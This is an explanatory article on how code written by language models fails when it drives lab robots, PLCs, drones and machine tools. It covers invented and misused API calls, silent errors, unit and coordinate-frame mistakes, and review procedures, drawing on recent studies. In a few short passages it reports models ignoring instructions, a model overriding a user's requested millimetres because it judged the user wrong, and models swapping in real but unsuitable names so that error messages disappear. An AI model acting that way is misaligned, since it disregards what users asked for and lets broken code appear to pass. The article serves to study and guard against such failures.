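# Failure modes when language models write code that drives physical equipment

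## How code written by a language model comes to move a machine

A language model learns from very large amounts of text and writes text in answer to a request, called the prompt. That text can be program code, and some of it controls physical equipment such as robot arms, production lines, and machines that pipette liquids or cut metal. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding agents, which developers first made for fixing bugs in ordinary software, now also produce and debug the code that runs robots, lab instruments and factory equipment. An agent here is a language model inside a larger program that carries out the model's output, feeds the result back and lets the model continue.

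Code that a language model writes to move a machine can cause damage even when no one intends harm. A wrong number, a missing pause, or a mistaken assumption about where a part is may be enough. Following one request all the way to the machine shows where these mistakes enter.

### From the prompt to the actuator

A technician in a biology laboratory types "move this plate to the heater and hold it at 60 degrees". The plate is a plastic tray with 96 small wells. The robot is a Flex, a benchtop pipetting robot from Opentrons with a gripper that can carry plates. The heater is a Heater-Shaker, a module that sits in the robot's working area (the deck) and warms or shakes whatever is placed on it.

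The request does not specify the temperature scale, the length of the hold, or what should happen to the heater afterwards. The model may ask the user for these details or fill them in itself. If it fills them in, the program can be wrong even though every line works.

The result is a script in Python. After some lines that declare which objects stand on the deck and where, its core might look like this:

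```
heater.open_labware_latch()
protocol.move_labware(plate, new_location=adapter, use_gripper=True)
heater.close_labware_latch()
heater.set_and_wait_for_temperature(60)
protocol.delay(minutes=30)
heater.deactivate_heater()
```

The thirty minutes are a guess, since the technician gave no time. The plate has to go to `adapter`, the thermal block on top of the heater, because the heater itself counts as occupied once the block is on it. If the model leaves out `use_gripper=True`, the robot defaults to a manual move and pauses until a person moves the plate (Opentrons, *Moving Labware*). If the model leaves out the last line, the heater stays on after the program ends (Opentrons, *Heater-Shaker Module*). Its 60 °C setting is well above the 49 °C at which the Opentrons app warns that the module is hot to the touch (Opentrons, *Software Control*).

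The script's commands belong to an API, the set of named commands and parameters through which a program uses a device or library. A mistake enters here when the code relies on a command to do something it doesn't do. Opentrons' reference page for the module, *Heater-Shaker*, lists two commands with similar names. `set_and_wait_for_temperature` pauses the script until the heater reaches its target, while `set_target_temperature` sets the target and lets the script continue immediately. If the script used the second command instead of the first, without a separate command to wait, the thirty minutes would begin while the plate was still cold.

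The driver is the software layer below the API that turns a named command into signals for one particular device. This heater receives short lines of text over a USB cable, such as `M104 S60`, which sets the target to 60 °C. The heater replies `M104 OK`, but according to Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker G-Codes* this only acknowledges the command. The driver has to send another command, `M105`, to learn the actual temperature. People who build their own applications write code at this level, and a language model can write it for them. The model can then make mistakes that the vendor's API would have prevented, such as tying the program to a fixed port name. Opentrons' *Heater-Shaker G-Code Concepts* advises developers to find the heater by its identification numbers instead, since port names differ between computers.

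The last computer in the chain is the controller inside the heater, which runs a control loop. The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) divides such a loop into sensors, controllers and actuators. A sensor measures a physical property, the controller compares the measurement with the target and calculates a correction, and an actuator (a part that acts on the world when commanded, such as a motor, valve, heater or gripper) carries it out. The loop then repeats. Opentrons' product description, *Heater-Shaker*, gives a heating rate of about 10 °C per minute, so the module needs nearly four minutes to get from a room temperature of 23 °C to 60 °C. The controller measures only the temperature at its own sensor. If the plate sits crooked on the block, the liquid in the wells may be much cooler even though every layer of software reports success.

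### Five kinds of program

Robot scripts, usually written in Python, control arms and mobile robots. Li and colleagues use Code as Policies, a 2023 system, as their model case. In this system, a language model writes a script that calls a vision function to locate objects, does geometric calculations with the results, and calls functions that move the arm. The script may include feedback, such as a loop that repeats a grasp until it succeeds.

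Lab scripts, such as the plate program above, tell laboratory equipment which steps to carry out. They rely mostly on a declared layout (this plate in that slot) rather than cameras, so they depend heavily on whoever set up the deck.

G-code is the command language of computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers. A line consists of a code and its parameters. For example, `G1 X50` moves the tool in a straight line to position 50 on the X axis. A code's meaning and parameters can differ between dialects. `M104` sets the temperature of the nozzle on many 3D printers and the temperature of the heating plate on the Heater-Shaker. In Opentrons' *Thermocycler G-Codes*, written for a device that heats and cools samples in cycles, `M104` also accepts a hold time, a liquid volume and a heating rate.

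Firmware is the program stored in the memory of a microcontroller, a single-chip computer inside a device. It is usually written in C or C++ and directly controls the pins that connect to motors, heaters and sensors. The control loop in the Heater-Shaker is firmware, so only the electronics below it can stop a bad value.

A programmable logic controller (PLC) is the industrial computer that reads a production line's sensors and controls its motors, conveyors and grippers. Engineers can program it in Structured Text, a text language defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3. A language model can write Structured Text as readily as Python, but the two run very differently because a PLC executes its program in scans.

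Siemens' *Cycle and response times* (2014), a manual for the company's S7-1500 controllers, describes the scan. The controller copies the state of its inputs into memory, runs the program on that copy, writes the results to the outputs, and begins again. In the manual's example, one scan takes between 7 and 12 milliseconds. If a scan exceeds a maximum time, 150 milliseconds by default, the controller calls an error routine, or stops if the programmer has not supplied one.

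A PLC program cannot pause on a line until a gripper has closed, as a Python script can, because waiting there would hold up the whole scan and exceed its time limit. Instead, the program has to store its current step between scans and check on each scan whether that step is finished. It also reads a copy of the inputs, so if a signal changes just after the controller makes the copy, the change isn't available to the program until the next scan. For a program that takes 10 milliseconds, Siemens' *Interpretation of the measured variable "PN reaction time" via process image* gives a reaction time of 12 to 26 milliseconds, depending on when in the cycle the signal arrives.

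### Who chooses the commands, and who reads the code first

Some models control equipment without writing a program. Li and colleagues describe a spectrum from models that pick one action at a time from a fixed menu, seeing each result before picking the next, to models that write a program that will make such choices when it runs. In the plate example, laboratory staff could write and test two functions, one to move a plate and one to heat it for a given time, and leave the model to choose between them and fill in the values. Kitchin (2025), in *The Evolving Role of Programming and LLMs*, argues for the merits of this arrangement because the user keeps control over what code runs and, if someone has audited that code, the risks are known in principle. The arrangement is less flexible, since the model can only do things for which a function exists. The model can also still pick the wrong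 function or enter 600 instead of 60, and how much protection the reviewed functions give depends on the limits written into them.

The review *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes two research instruments that use a model's output differently. On an atomic force microscope, the agent directly runs Python that the model has written. On a machine for growing thin films, the model produces only structured text, which ordinary software parses and translates into one of a small set of operations.

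Systems differ in whether a person can read the code before it runs. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) presents a PLC assistant with four levels: giving advice, writing code, compiling it, and loading it onto the controller. The engineer starts the compiler and must explicitly confirm the loading, so they have a chance to read the program before the plant moves. *ModuLoop* (2026) instead uses a closed-loop debugger on low-level robot control code that a language model writes for tasks such as picking up and putting down objects. Such loops run a program, evaluate the result, repair the program and run it again.

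The loop saves labour and finds faults that a reader would miss. But on real equipment, a faulty line has physical effects the first time it runs, and so does each repair. Li and colleagues relay a warning from FAEA's developers that their robot agent's persistent retrying can be hazardous near people. Kitchin concedes that review demands expertise the user may not have, and that it becomes impractical when the code is very long or there are hundreds of calls to inspect.

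### How this differs from ordinary software

Version control can restore an earlier version of a robot program, as it can for a web page, but it can't undo what the program did to the robot's surroundings. The Heater-Shaker can heat a sample in minutes but has no active cooling, so a script that overshoots can only wait for the sample to cool, and a protein that has lost its shape in the heat may not recover it. Restarting equipment is also a problem in a factory. NIST notes that operators often have to plan outages days or weeks ahead, and that rebooting a component is usually not acceptable.

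The program may also lack correct information about the machine's state. In the plate script, the call to `move_labware` doesn't specify where the plate is, because the API has stored the position from the declaration at the top. If the technician has put the plate in slot D2 and the script declares D1, the gripper goes to D1. Similarly, after a reset, the status of the latch that holds plates on the heater is "unknown" until the program closes it, whatever its physical position. Written documentation supplies only some of this information. Kersting and Benndorf gave their assistant the signal list and the labels of a small sorting plant, and still had to tell it where the magazines stood and which way the belt ran.

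*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a PLC program interacts with the equipment it controls, and the description holds well beyond PLCs. In each scan, the program takes its inputs X and its remembered state C, and computes outputs Y and a new C. The plant, meaning the controlled equipment and the material it handles, has its own state P, which changes under Y and outside conditions. The sensors then derive the next X from P. The program never reads P directly, so it has to rely on assumptions about anything the sensors do not measure.

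Sending a command does not guarantee that the machine has completed the action. Kim and colleagues give the example of a gripper on a lift. The program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slower than usual but still within its specification, the lift leaves the workpiece behind, even though the commands and their order are correct.

Testing is also harder on physical equipment. Software projects usually come with tests that a programmer can run after every edit with little effort. Each test on equipment uses machine time and material, and someone has to restore the starting conditions before the next one. A single success also doesn't show that the program will work reliably.

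### Loud and silent errors

A loud error stops the program and prints a message. Kitchin gives an example in which a model invents a class, with plausible methods, that the instrument library doesn't contain. Python halts when it reaches a line like that. A silent error raises no message, so the program runs and the equipment does the wrong thing.

Whether a mistake raises an error or reaches the machine depends largely on the checks built into the API. If the plate script sends the gripper to an occupied slot, or to a heater whose latch is closed, the Opentrons API raises an error. If the script uses the gripper to carry a type of plate that isn't on the supported list, the API raises no error or warning, and if the plate's definition lacks grip data, the gripper uses default values for position and force. A new software version can change these checks. Up to version 2.25 of the API, the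 heater's target had a lower limit of 37 °C, but a script can now set a target below room temperature, which the module cannot reach.

Errors that halt a program are easier to find, but they can still cause harm. If a program halts after turning a heater on and before turning it off, the heater stays on.

### What each safeguard examines

A static check examines a program's text without running it. Static checks range from compiling, which a wrong program can pass, to formal proof. In the plate script, a static check could find a misspelt command or a missing `deactivate_heater`.

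In a dry run, the operator checks what the program would command by running the exact program with the hardware disconnected, or connected but without material or full power. The operator then reads the trace, the recorded list of operations with their values and times. The trace would show, for example, a thirty-minute hold where the technician wanted three minutes.

In closed-loop simulation, the program runs against a model of the equipment that responds to its commands and returns sensor readings. This shows how the program and the equipment affect each other, for example when a gripper is slow or a heater takes four minutes to warm up. Vendors use the word "simulation" more loosely. In what Opentrons calls simulation, the heater's temperature reads a placeholder 23 °C until the script sets a target, which is closer to a dry run.

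An interlock blocks or stops an action unless the equipment meets a set condition at that moment, whatever the control program commands. Examples are a door switch that cuts power to a spindle and a thermal fuse in a heater. In chemical plants and refineries, whole safety systems work this way, with their own sensors, logic and actuators. According to NIST, they bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a set threshold, and they are often independent of the ordinary controls, so a failure in those controls does not disable them. A safe state is the condition equipment should enter when something fails, such as heater off and axis braked.

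## Checking that every command exists and does what the code assumes

The core of the plate script is six commands. Each has to exist in the library version installed on that robot, accept the parameters the script passes, and do what the next lines assume. Someone who knows the Opentrons library can check six commands in a minute. Checking three hundred lines for an unfamiliar pump takes longer, so it helps to know which mistakes are obvious when the code runs.

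### From a crash to a plausible reading

The loudest mistake is a call to something that doesn't exist:

```
heater.heat_to(60)
# AttributeError: no attribute 'heat_to'
```

Python stops at this line. In C++ or Structured Text, the compiler rejects the program before anything reaches the machine.

A call from an older version of a library is just as loud if the library has since removed it. ROS (Robot Operating System), a framework through which the parts of a robot's software exchange messages, comes in two generations with different libraries. A C++ program for ROS2 that still asks for the ROS1 header doesn't build:

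```
#include <ros/ros.h>           // ROS1
#include <rclcpp/rclcpp.hpp>   // ROS2
```

If the old call is still valid and only a default or a limit has changed, there may be no message. For example, Opentrons later dropped the heater's lower limit of 37 °C, so a script that relied on that limit to reject a mistyped 6 °C would now get no error.

Wrong parameters can go either way. Python complains about a parameter name it doesn't know, but it accepts both of these lines:

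```
protocol.delay(minutes=30)   # half an hour
protocol.delay(30)           # thirty seconds
```

The first parameter is seconds, so the second line ends the hold after half a minute. Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, describe a similar mistake with keyboard input. A program used key code 20 to check for Caps Lock, but its library reads 20 as the letter T.

A real function with correct parameters can still be the wrong function:

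```
heater.set_target_temperature(60)   # does not wait
protocol.delay(minutes=30)
```

Every name and number here is right, so only a reader who knows the difference between the two heater commands will see the mistake.

Names of places, objects and signals are harder still, because they often stand in the program as plain text that no compiler checks:

```
pub = node.create_publisher(Twist, "/cmd_val", 10)
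pub.publish(stop)
```

If code sends a stop message to a misspelling of `/cmd_vel`, the channel the robot listens on, ROS creates the misspelt channel without an error and the robot never receives the message. A mobile base without its own timeout then keeps moving at its last speed. Other interfaces check such names. The Opentrons library, for instance, rejects a plate type it has no definition for.

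At the quiet end is a single wrong bit in a register, a small memory cell inside a chip whose bits switch its functions on and off:

```
write_register(MAIN_CTRL, 0x02);   // UV mode needs 0x0A
```

*EmbedGym* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a mistake like this kept a sensor in ambient-light mode. The firmware compiled without errors, and the log showed UV readings of zero, which are normal indoors.

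### Why models get interfaces wrong

A language model writes the call that its training text and the prompt make likely. That call is usually right for a library with many published examples, but one manufacturer's syringe pump may have only a manual and a handful of scripts. Gao, Fan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 studies in *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* and concluded that models invent more when they work with private code and proprietary APIs, which they have seen too little of. Invented code often resembles something better known. Tufano and colleagues found a graphics processor program that used the keyword `__global` instead of the required `__global__`, and suspect that the model was approximating an unfamiliar language extension from a familiar one.

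Training text also mixes ten-year-old forum answers with current documentation, and nothing in the training separates them by version. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on thirteen models, up to GPT-5.5, using 29 versions of three Python libraries for numerical work. In a task where the model had to supply a missing call in real code, describing what the function should do raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Stating the library version as well did not raise it further. Even the strongest models scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had not.

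When a model chose wrongly in this test, it most often chose another real function from the same library, so a crash may not reveal the mistake. The test was harsher than normal use because the models had no tools and could not reason before answering. In a repeat with reasoning switched on, scores rose, but the gap between stable and changed functions kept widening from release to release. The three libraries are among the best documented in Python, so there is little reason to expect better results with a vendor's library.

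Import lines, in which a program names the libraries it needs, show the same tendency. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 generated programs and found import errors in 84. They counted 93 wrong paths to things that exist, compared with 28 imports of things that don't exist and 17 uses of a superseded interface. The programs were for frameworks that change unusually fast, so this error rate is probably near the top of the range.

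Putting the facts into the prompt helps, but the model may still not use them. Chen and Huang (2023), in *Forgetful Large Language Models*, asked three models of the time for a program that makes a robot arm pick up a measuring cylinder, pour its contents into a beaker and put it back. The prompt listed the available functions and the dimensions of the objects. None of the 30 programs completed the task. Nearly all contained factual errors, such as made-up dimensions in place of the ones supplied, and most had impractical steps, such as releasing the cylinder at the beaker. Adding a sentence to stress that all the information was factual made no difference. When Chen and Huang instead provided a function that let the program look up the dimensions as it ran, and put a reminder of the main constraints next to the request, 17 of 30 programs worked.

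In *Deploying and Evaluating LLMs to Program Service Mobile Robots*, Hu, Lucchetti and colleagues (2023) had five models write programs for a robot with eight functions, covering 16 tasks in five phrasings each. For four of the models, between 33.7% and 80.5% of the robot execution errors were attempts to go to places or pick up objects that didn't exist. The phrase "come back and tell me" caused many of these errors. A correct program first uses a function supplied in the prompt to store the starting point. Many programs skipped that step and sent the robot to a room guessed from the context, such as a kitchen that wasn't in the request.

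Nobody would use those models for this work now, and errors that produce a message have become easy to fix. *ABC-Bench* (2026) had a model write Opentrons scripts for joining pieces of DNA. The most frequent errors were wrong names for types of plate and wrong gripper commands. The model corrected them in one round after seeing the error message, and all three experiments on the real robot succeeded. Three experiments is a small sample, but they used the same family of equipment as the plate script.

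Models still ignore documentation, though less often than they used to. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 270 changes to Python libraries, all made after the models' training data ended in 2023. When the models were given only a short description of the change, about 75% of their programs made some use of it, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, the figures rose to 93% and 66%. Modified functions caused more errors than new or removed ones, probably because the old usage differs from the new one only in a detail. Asking the model to reason first and then check its own code against the documentation raised the share that ran by about 11 percentage points. The models were small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

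### How many of the errors are silent

In *Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Pavel, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2025) asked language models for a small program that switches off a car's windscreen wipers when the hood is open. The program had to use the COVESA Vehicle Signal Specification, a public standard that gives each signal in a vehicle a fixed name. Seven small models that ran locally produced nothing sensible. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Codex each received three prompts of increasing detail and had several rounds to repair their code using error messages. Each program started with a score of 1.0 and lost 0.2 for each compile or runtime error and 0.1 for each wrong or misused signal.

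With a one-line prompt, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Codex all used signals that did not exist, and repair raised their scores only to between 0.4 and 0.5. Adding a list of 20 real signals to the prompt stopped this, but all three models then used `Wiping.System.Mode`, which is on the list, instead of the correct `Wiping.Mode`. When the prompt also contained a code skeleton, GPT-4.1 produced a correct program after one repair and GPT-4o after two. Codex never produced a correct program. In its last two rounds, the program ran but the wipers stayed on.

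This evidence comes from one task and a handful of runs on models from 2025 or earlier, but it shows an obvious error turning into a harder-to-notice one as the prompt improves. The scoring also reflects the priorities of ordinary programming. It deducts twice as much for a crash as for a wrong signal, so a program that leaves the wipers running over an open hood scores 0.9. For code that drives equipment, those weights should be reversed.

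Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2026) built a much larger benchmark, *ROSTrans*. They took code from 70 ROS1 projects, removed the central parts, and asked six models to complete the code for ROS2. The benchmark had 108 tasks, with five attempts each. An automatic procedure built each program, started it, sent it messages and compared its answers with the expected ones. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 10.9% of the time on a single attempt. Across all six models, the attempts ended as follows.

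| Outcome | Attempts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 254 | 8% |
| Built and started, but behaved wrongly | 1,034 | 32% |
| Built, then stopped on a missing module | 483 | 15% |
| Built, then failed in another way | 311 | 10% |
| Did not build | 844 | 26% |
| Required files missing from the answer | 273 | 8% |
| Timeout or fault in the test system | 38 | 1% |

More than half of the attempts (56.5%) therefore built and then failed. That figure somewhat overstates the number of silent errors because it includes Python programs with missing modules. Python has no compile step, so these programs fail only when they start, but anyone who starts one will see the error. The main concern is the 1,034 programs that started normally and then did the wrong thing. For example, one original program requested a list of music albums and then the titles on each. The model's version used valid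 ROS2 calls throughout but made only one request.

The great majority of the missing packages were real ROS1 packages that the original code had used and the models should have dropped or replaced. The models rarely invented packages. Part of the low pass rate comes from the design of the test, since a model couldn't change the build settings to declare a package it needed. Under the same settings, Claude Opus 4.6 still solved 49.1% of the tasks when it saw the build and test output and had three rounds of repair. No robot moved in any of these tests, so they did not check whether a correct message leads to a correct movement.

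Evidence from everyday programming supports the same conclusion. Tufano and colleagues searched public code repositories for changes whose descriptions blamed an AI tool for a mistake, and confirmed 230. They added 453 ChatGPT exchanges in which the code contained a visible mistake, and interviews with 20 people who program with such tools. From these they catalogued 87 types of problem. Misuse of real calls (36 cases of calling the wrong API and 32 of calling the right one with wrong parameters) was about as common as calls to functions that don't exist (nearly 70).

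Invented functions outnumbered misused calls 47 to 35 in the conversations, but in the repositories, where someone had already accepted the code, misused calls were more common, 24 to 15. This is what one would expect if programmers catch the crash from an invented function while still talking to the model but miss a misused call, which is less obvious, until later. The numbers are small, though, and exclude errors that nobody noticed. The researchers also traced 116 problems to the model's own behaviour, 27 of them to invented APIs and 24 to ignored instructions.

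### Does it matter if a command doesn't exist?

Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented methods hardly matter because they produce an error as soon as the code runs. The programmer then fixes the error or gives the message back to the model, and many coding agents do this without help. Prose has no such check, so a false statement in an essay can go unnoticed. Willison sees the real risk in mistakes that no compiler or interpreter catches, which are easier to overlook when the code is tidy and has sensible names and comments. He recommends running the code and watching it work.

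The evidence supports this ranking. The Opentrons errors in *ABC-Bench* disappeared after one message, and invented functions were the smaller group of mistakes that reached the repositories. But the argument depends on the error appearing immediately and without causing harm, and neither is certain when the code runs on equipment.

Python looks up a name only when it reaches the line that uses it:

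```
arm.grasp(part)
arm.lift(0.2)
arm.place_gently(tray)   # no such method
```

The program fails on the third line, with the part 20 centimetres above the table. In the plate script, an invented command in the last line would fail after the half-hour hold, with the sample already processed and the heater still on. What the outputs do after a crash depends on the equipment, and the programmer has to handle that separately. A compiled language avoids this problem because the compiler checks every function name before the first movement, but the compiler doesn't check the text strings that name signals and places.

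Error handlers are worse, because normal runs never reach them:

```
try:
    arm.move_to(shelf)
except MotionError:
    arm.retract_safely()   # no such method
```

This program can work for months, but the first time the arm hits something, the handler fails and the arm stays where it is. Willison reports regretting it almost every time he assumed that code he hadn't run would work. His examples are a branch that rarely runs and an error message that was not supposed to occur.

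An error handler can also hide an invented command. If the code catches every kind of error, writes "retrying" to a log and carries on, then a call to a command that doesn't exist, normally the most noticeable error, only adds a line to the log.

Fixing an invented name carries a further risk, because a model can make the error message disappear by substituting a real but unsuitable name. The wiper study shows how easily two real names get confused. Tufano and colleagues describe a conversation in which the model replaced one invented method with others and, after a few rounds, returned to the original problem. When code controls a machine, each such attempt may cause the machine to move.

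Willison is right that a command that exists but does the wrong thing is more dangerous than one that doesn't exist. But an invented command is harmless only if it fails while the hardware is disconnected, so someone has to run every branch of the program before connecting the hardware.

### A working procedure

The first step is to give the model documentation before it writes any code. Cipollone and colleagues found that a description of the function helps but a version number alone doesn't, so the prompt should include the pages that describe version 2.20, not just "use version 2.20". *AEGIS* (2026), a system that checks Opentrons scripts for mistakes, puts a short API reference into the prompt so that the result doesn't depend on what a particular model learned about the library in training. The documentation should also include the names of signals, topics, positions, plate types and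 network addresses that exist only in this installation, with a line on what each one does. With a bare list, the model still has to choose between `Wiping.Mode` and `Wiping.System.Mode`. In Chen and Huang's method, the program gets important values, such as the height of a beaker, from a function that a person has checked, which is better than putting the numbers in the prompt.

Versions need pinning, which means recording the exact version of each library, driver and firmware and installing no other. Otherwise, a program checked on Monday may run on Thursday with a different library. An Opentrons script declares the API version it was written for in its opening lines, and that line should be checked too, since the model may have copied it from an old example. Pinning doesn't remove the mixture of versions from the model's training data, so the next step is still necessary.

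Someone then lists every call in the program and looks each one up in the library as installed on the machine. A short script can extract the list, and Python can display what the installed function accepts:

```
import inspect
from opentrons.protocol_api import ProtocolContext
inspect.signature(ProtocolContext.delay)
# parameters: seconds=0, minutes=0, msg=None
```

This takes a second and exposes the mistake in `delay(30)`. The installed library is more reliable than a website, which may describe another version or leave things out. Cipollone and colleagues mention a part of the PyTorch library that was in use from the earliest releases but missing from the official documentation until 2024. The signature shows whether the function exists and what its parameters are. The reader then has to check the description to learn whether the command waits for the action to finish, what it returns,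 and what it does if the action fails. Software can compare text names with a list exported from the installation. For register values, somebody has to check each bit against the chip's datasheet, then change what the sensor measures and confirm that the reading follows.

Looking up each command reliably catches those that are invented, removed or misspelt, and catches wrong parameters fairly reliably. It is poor at catching a real function that is wrong for the purpose, because the reader has to know the purpose. It helps to note beside each call that moves or heats something what should be true of the machine afterwards, so that a reviewer can compare the note with the command's documented effect instead of guessing the intention.

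Error handlers need faults that somebody causes on purpose. With the hardware disconnected, a programmer can replace a command with a stand-in that always fails:

```
from unittest.mock import Mock
arm.move_to = Mock(side_effect=MotionError("test"))
run_program(arm)
```

If the handler calls `retract_safely()`, which the driver doesn't have, the mistake now appears on a screen. The stand-in for the rest of the arm must have only the methods that the real driver has, since a permissive one will accept an invented name (Python's `Mock` does so unless the programmer gives it a specification). The test has to simulate a fault for each handler, such as a refused movement, a sensor that stops responding, or a heater that never reaches its target. Handlers should catch only the errors they can deal with, so that a misspelt command still stops the program.

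## Checking units, scales and coordinate frames

Looking up a call shows that a command takes a number, but often not which unit the number has to be in. Take a command that turns one joint of a robot arm:

```
arm.rotate_joint(90)   # degrees or radians?
```

A call can use a real command and pass a number where one is expected, but still use the wrong unit. If the model writes an angle in degrees and the driver takes radians, no error appears, because the program passes only the number 90. Python, C++ and Structured Text also add metres to millimetres without a warning when both are stored as ordinary numbers.

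### What the machine does with the wrong unit

If code sends 90 degrees as the number 90 to a driver that expects radians, it commands 14.32 turns, since a full turn is about 6.28 radians. A joint that turns freely makes 14 full turns and stops 116.6 degrees from where it started. Most arm joints can't turn that far, so the controller rejects the command or the joint trips its limit. The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If code sends a quarter turn as 1.57 radians to a driver that expects degrees, the joint moves by 1.57 degrees.

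| Number in the code | Meant as | Read as | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | degrees | radians | 14 turns plus 116.6°, or a joint limit trips |
| 1.57 | radians | degrees | The joint barely turns |
| 0.25 | metres | millimetres | The tool moves a quarter of a millimetre |
| 250 | millimetres | metres | The target is 250 m away |
| `X10` | millimetres | inches | The tool goes to 254 mm |
| 600 | mm per minute | mm per second | The tool moves 60 times too fast |

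A range check compares each value with a permitted minimum and maximum, so it misses unit errors that stay within those limits. *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code* (2026) uses preset bounds of this kind for each device. On any robot arm, a range check will catch a target 250 metres away, but not a movement of a quarter of a millimetre. If `X10` is read as 10 inches (254 mm), the check will catch the error on an axis 200 mm long but not on one 500 mm long. It can also miss a speed of 600 mm per second where 10 was intended, because 600 is ordinary for an industrial arm.

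A unit error can cause damage even when the resulting move stays within the machine's limits. If a program should lift a pipette 0.25 metres clear of a plate before moving sideways, but lifts it 0.25 millimetres instead, the sideways move drags the tip through the wells.

A G-code program may not specify its units. `G20` selects inches and `G21` selects millimetres, and the choice stays in force until another line changes it. A program with neither command runs in whatever mode the machine is already in, so the same file can cut a part correctly in one workshop and turn a 10 mm move into a 254 mm move in another.

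Unit errors can also arise in a calculation, before any command. Python's sine function takes radians:

```
height = 400 * math.sin(90)   # 357.6, not 400
```

The line should give the height of a 400 mm arm pointing straight up. The result is 42 mm too low and entirely plausible.

Controllers store sensor readings on their own numerical scales. A Siemens S7 controller represents the top of an analogue sensor's normal range as 27,648, but a model may well divide by 32,767, the largest value that fits in a signed 16-bit integer. With a pressure sensor that covers 0 to 10 bar, a true pressure of 9 bar appears in the program as 7.6 bar, and an alarm set to 8 bar doesn't go off until the pressure reaches almost 9.5 bar. At low pressure the error is too small for most people to notice.

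### Right units, wrong frame

A coordinate frame is an origin and a set of axis directions. A robot's base, camera and gripper each have one, as does the room. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) mentions that a simple commercial robot may have up to 81 frames. The three numbers that give a position don't identify its frame, so the program and the driver must use the same one for the position to be meaningful.

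Drone code often has to convert between coordinate frames. *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025) describes a drone that takes instructions in ordinary language and needs an explicit conversion between two conventions. The axes point north, east and down in one, and east, north and up in the other, which is usual in robotics. In the robotics convention, a command to fly to (5, 0, 2) means 5 metres east and 2 metres up. If the flight controller uses the other convention and the command isn't converted, the drone flies 5 metres north and 2 metres down.

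Two coordinate frames can differ in both scale and direction. *CARLA-Air* (2026) joins two simulators, one that uses centimetres with the vertical axis pointing up and one that uses metres with it pointing down. A point 10 metres above the origin is (0, 0, 1000) in the first and (0, 0, −10) in the second. Code that converts from the first to the second by dividing by 100, but doesn't flip the sign, puts the drone 10 metres below the origin.

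Orientation errors are harder to catch, because few people can check orientations by eye. Robot software often writes an orientation as a quaternion, a set of four numbers (x, y, z and w). *In-Context Robot Learning with VLM Agents* (2026) uses an interface that puts w last, while the interface in *Video2World* (2026) puts it first. With w last, (1, 0, 0, 0) is a half turn about the x axis, which points the tool down at the table. With w first, it means no rotation, and the tool points up. Both are valid orientations, so checking that the quaternion is well formed doesn't catch the error.

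Machine tools also use coordinate frames. A G-code program usually measures from a zero point that the operator has set on the workpiece, and `X10` sends the tool to the wrong place if the zero point from the previous job is still active. *Few-Shot VLM-Based G-Code and HMI Verification in CNC Machining* (2025) lists incorrect coordinate systems among the problems people face when debugging G-code by hand. Range checks often miss this error because the wrong position is still within the machine's travel limits.

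### Which unit a model assumes

Tufano and colleagues, discussing wrong parameters in general, suspect that models mix the conventions of libraries that do similar things. Units are an obvious candidate for this kind of mistake, and the unit a model assumes can differ between model families.

*Enhancing Reasoning to Adapt Large Language Models for Domain-Specific Applications* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) describes a test of five models on 25 drawing tasks with gdspy, a Python library for chip layouts. The library's default unit is the micrometre, but Wen and Zhang deliberately asked for basic shapes in millimetres, so the code for a circle with a radius of 10 mm has to give the radius as 10,000.

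Llama models tended to write code as if the library worked in millimetres. Such a program passes 10, which gives a circle with a radius of 10 micrometres instead of the intended 10 millimetres. Claude models sometimes used nanometres, which would give 10,000,000 and a radius of 10 metres. GPT-4o occasionally used metres, which would give 0.01 and a radius of 10 nanometres. Any of these programs can run without an error.

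The Llama 3 models sometimes correctly recalled that the default unit was the micrometre, but concluded that the user was wrong to ask for millimetres and drew the shape without scaling it. Wen and Zhang tried four models as assessors of 20 drafts from several models, and results improved for all four. Since model families tend to choose different wrong units, a second draft from another family may expose an assumption that the same model would repeat.

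del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, set an agent a problem from a spacecraft-trajectory competition, the design of an asteroid-mining campaign. They took 20 drafts by Gemini 2.5 Pro, let the agent debug each for up to 20 rounds, and went through the resulting attempts by hand. They judged inconsistent units and coordinate systems to be the most critical and widespread error. Programs mixed kilometres with metres and days with seconds, often because the problem statement used one unit and a library another.

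The model was also poor at recognising the cause of a failure. In one failure, the program passed a distance in astronomical units to a routine that needed kilometres. An astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million kilometres, so the routine would put the Earth 1 kilometre from the Sun. When the routine found no trajectory, the model often concluded that the launch window was too narrow, widened it and tried again.

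One study produced drawings and the other trajectory files, and neither drove any equipment. The models were from 2024 and 2025. The studies show that models make this mistake easily, but not how often current models make it when their code runs on a machine.

The 2026 evidence is closer to equipment but deals less with units. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), Claude Code wrote and repeatedly rewrote the program for a simulated robot arm that had to stack one cube on another, with a tolerance of about 2 cm. The program used the wrong sign on one axis when it converted camera pixels into positions. This error shifts a point by twice its distance from zero on that axis, so a cube at 3 cm appears at -3 cm, 6 cm from its true position. The program also made a mistake about the camera's orientation, and the two errors together put the arm 5 to 8 cm off.

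The agent adjusted the movements in six rewrites, but the success rate stayed at 0%. On a real arm, each rewrite would have caused another misplaced grasp. The agent then traced the fault to the camera calculation. Correcting the sign raised the rate to 33%, and correcting the orientation raised it to 45%. As in the trajectory study, the model first tuned something that was not broken, but this time it found the cause, apparently because the error was too large and too constant to come from poor tuning.

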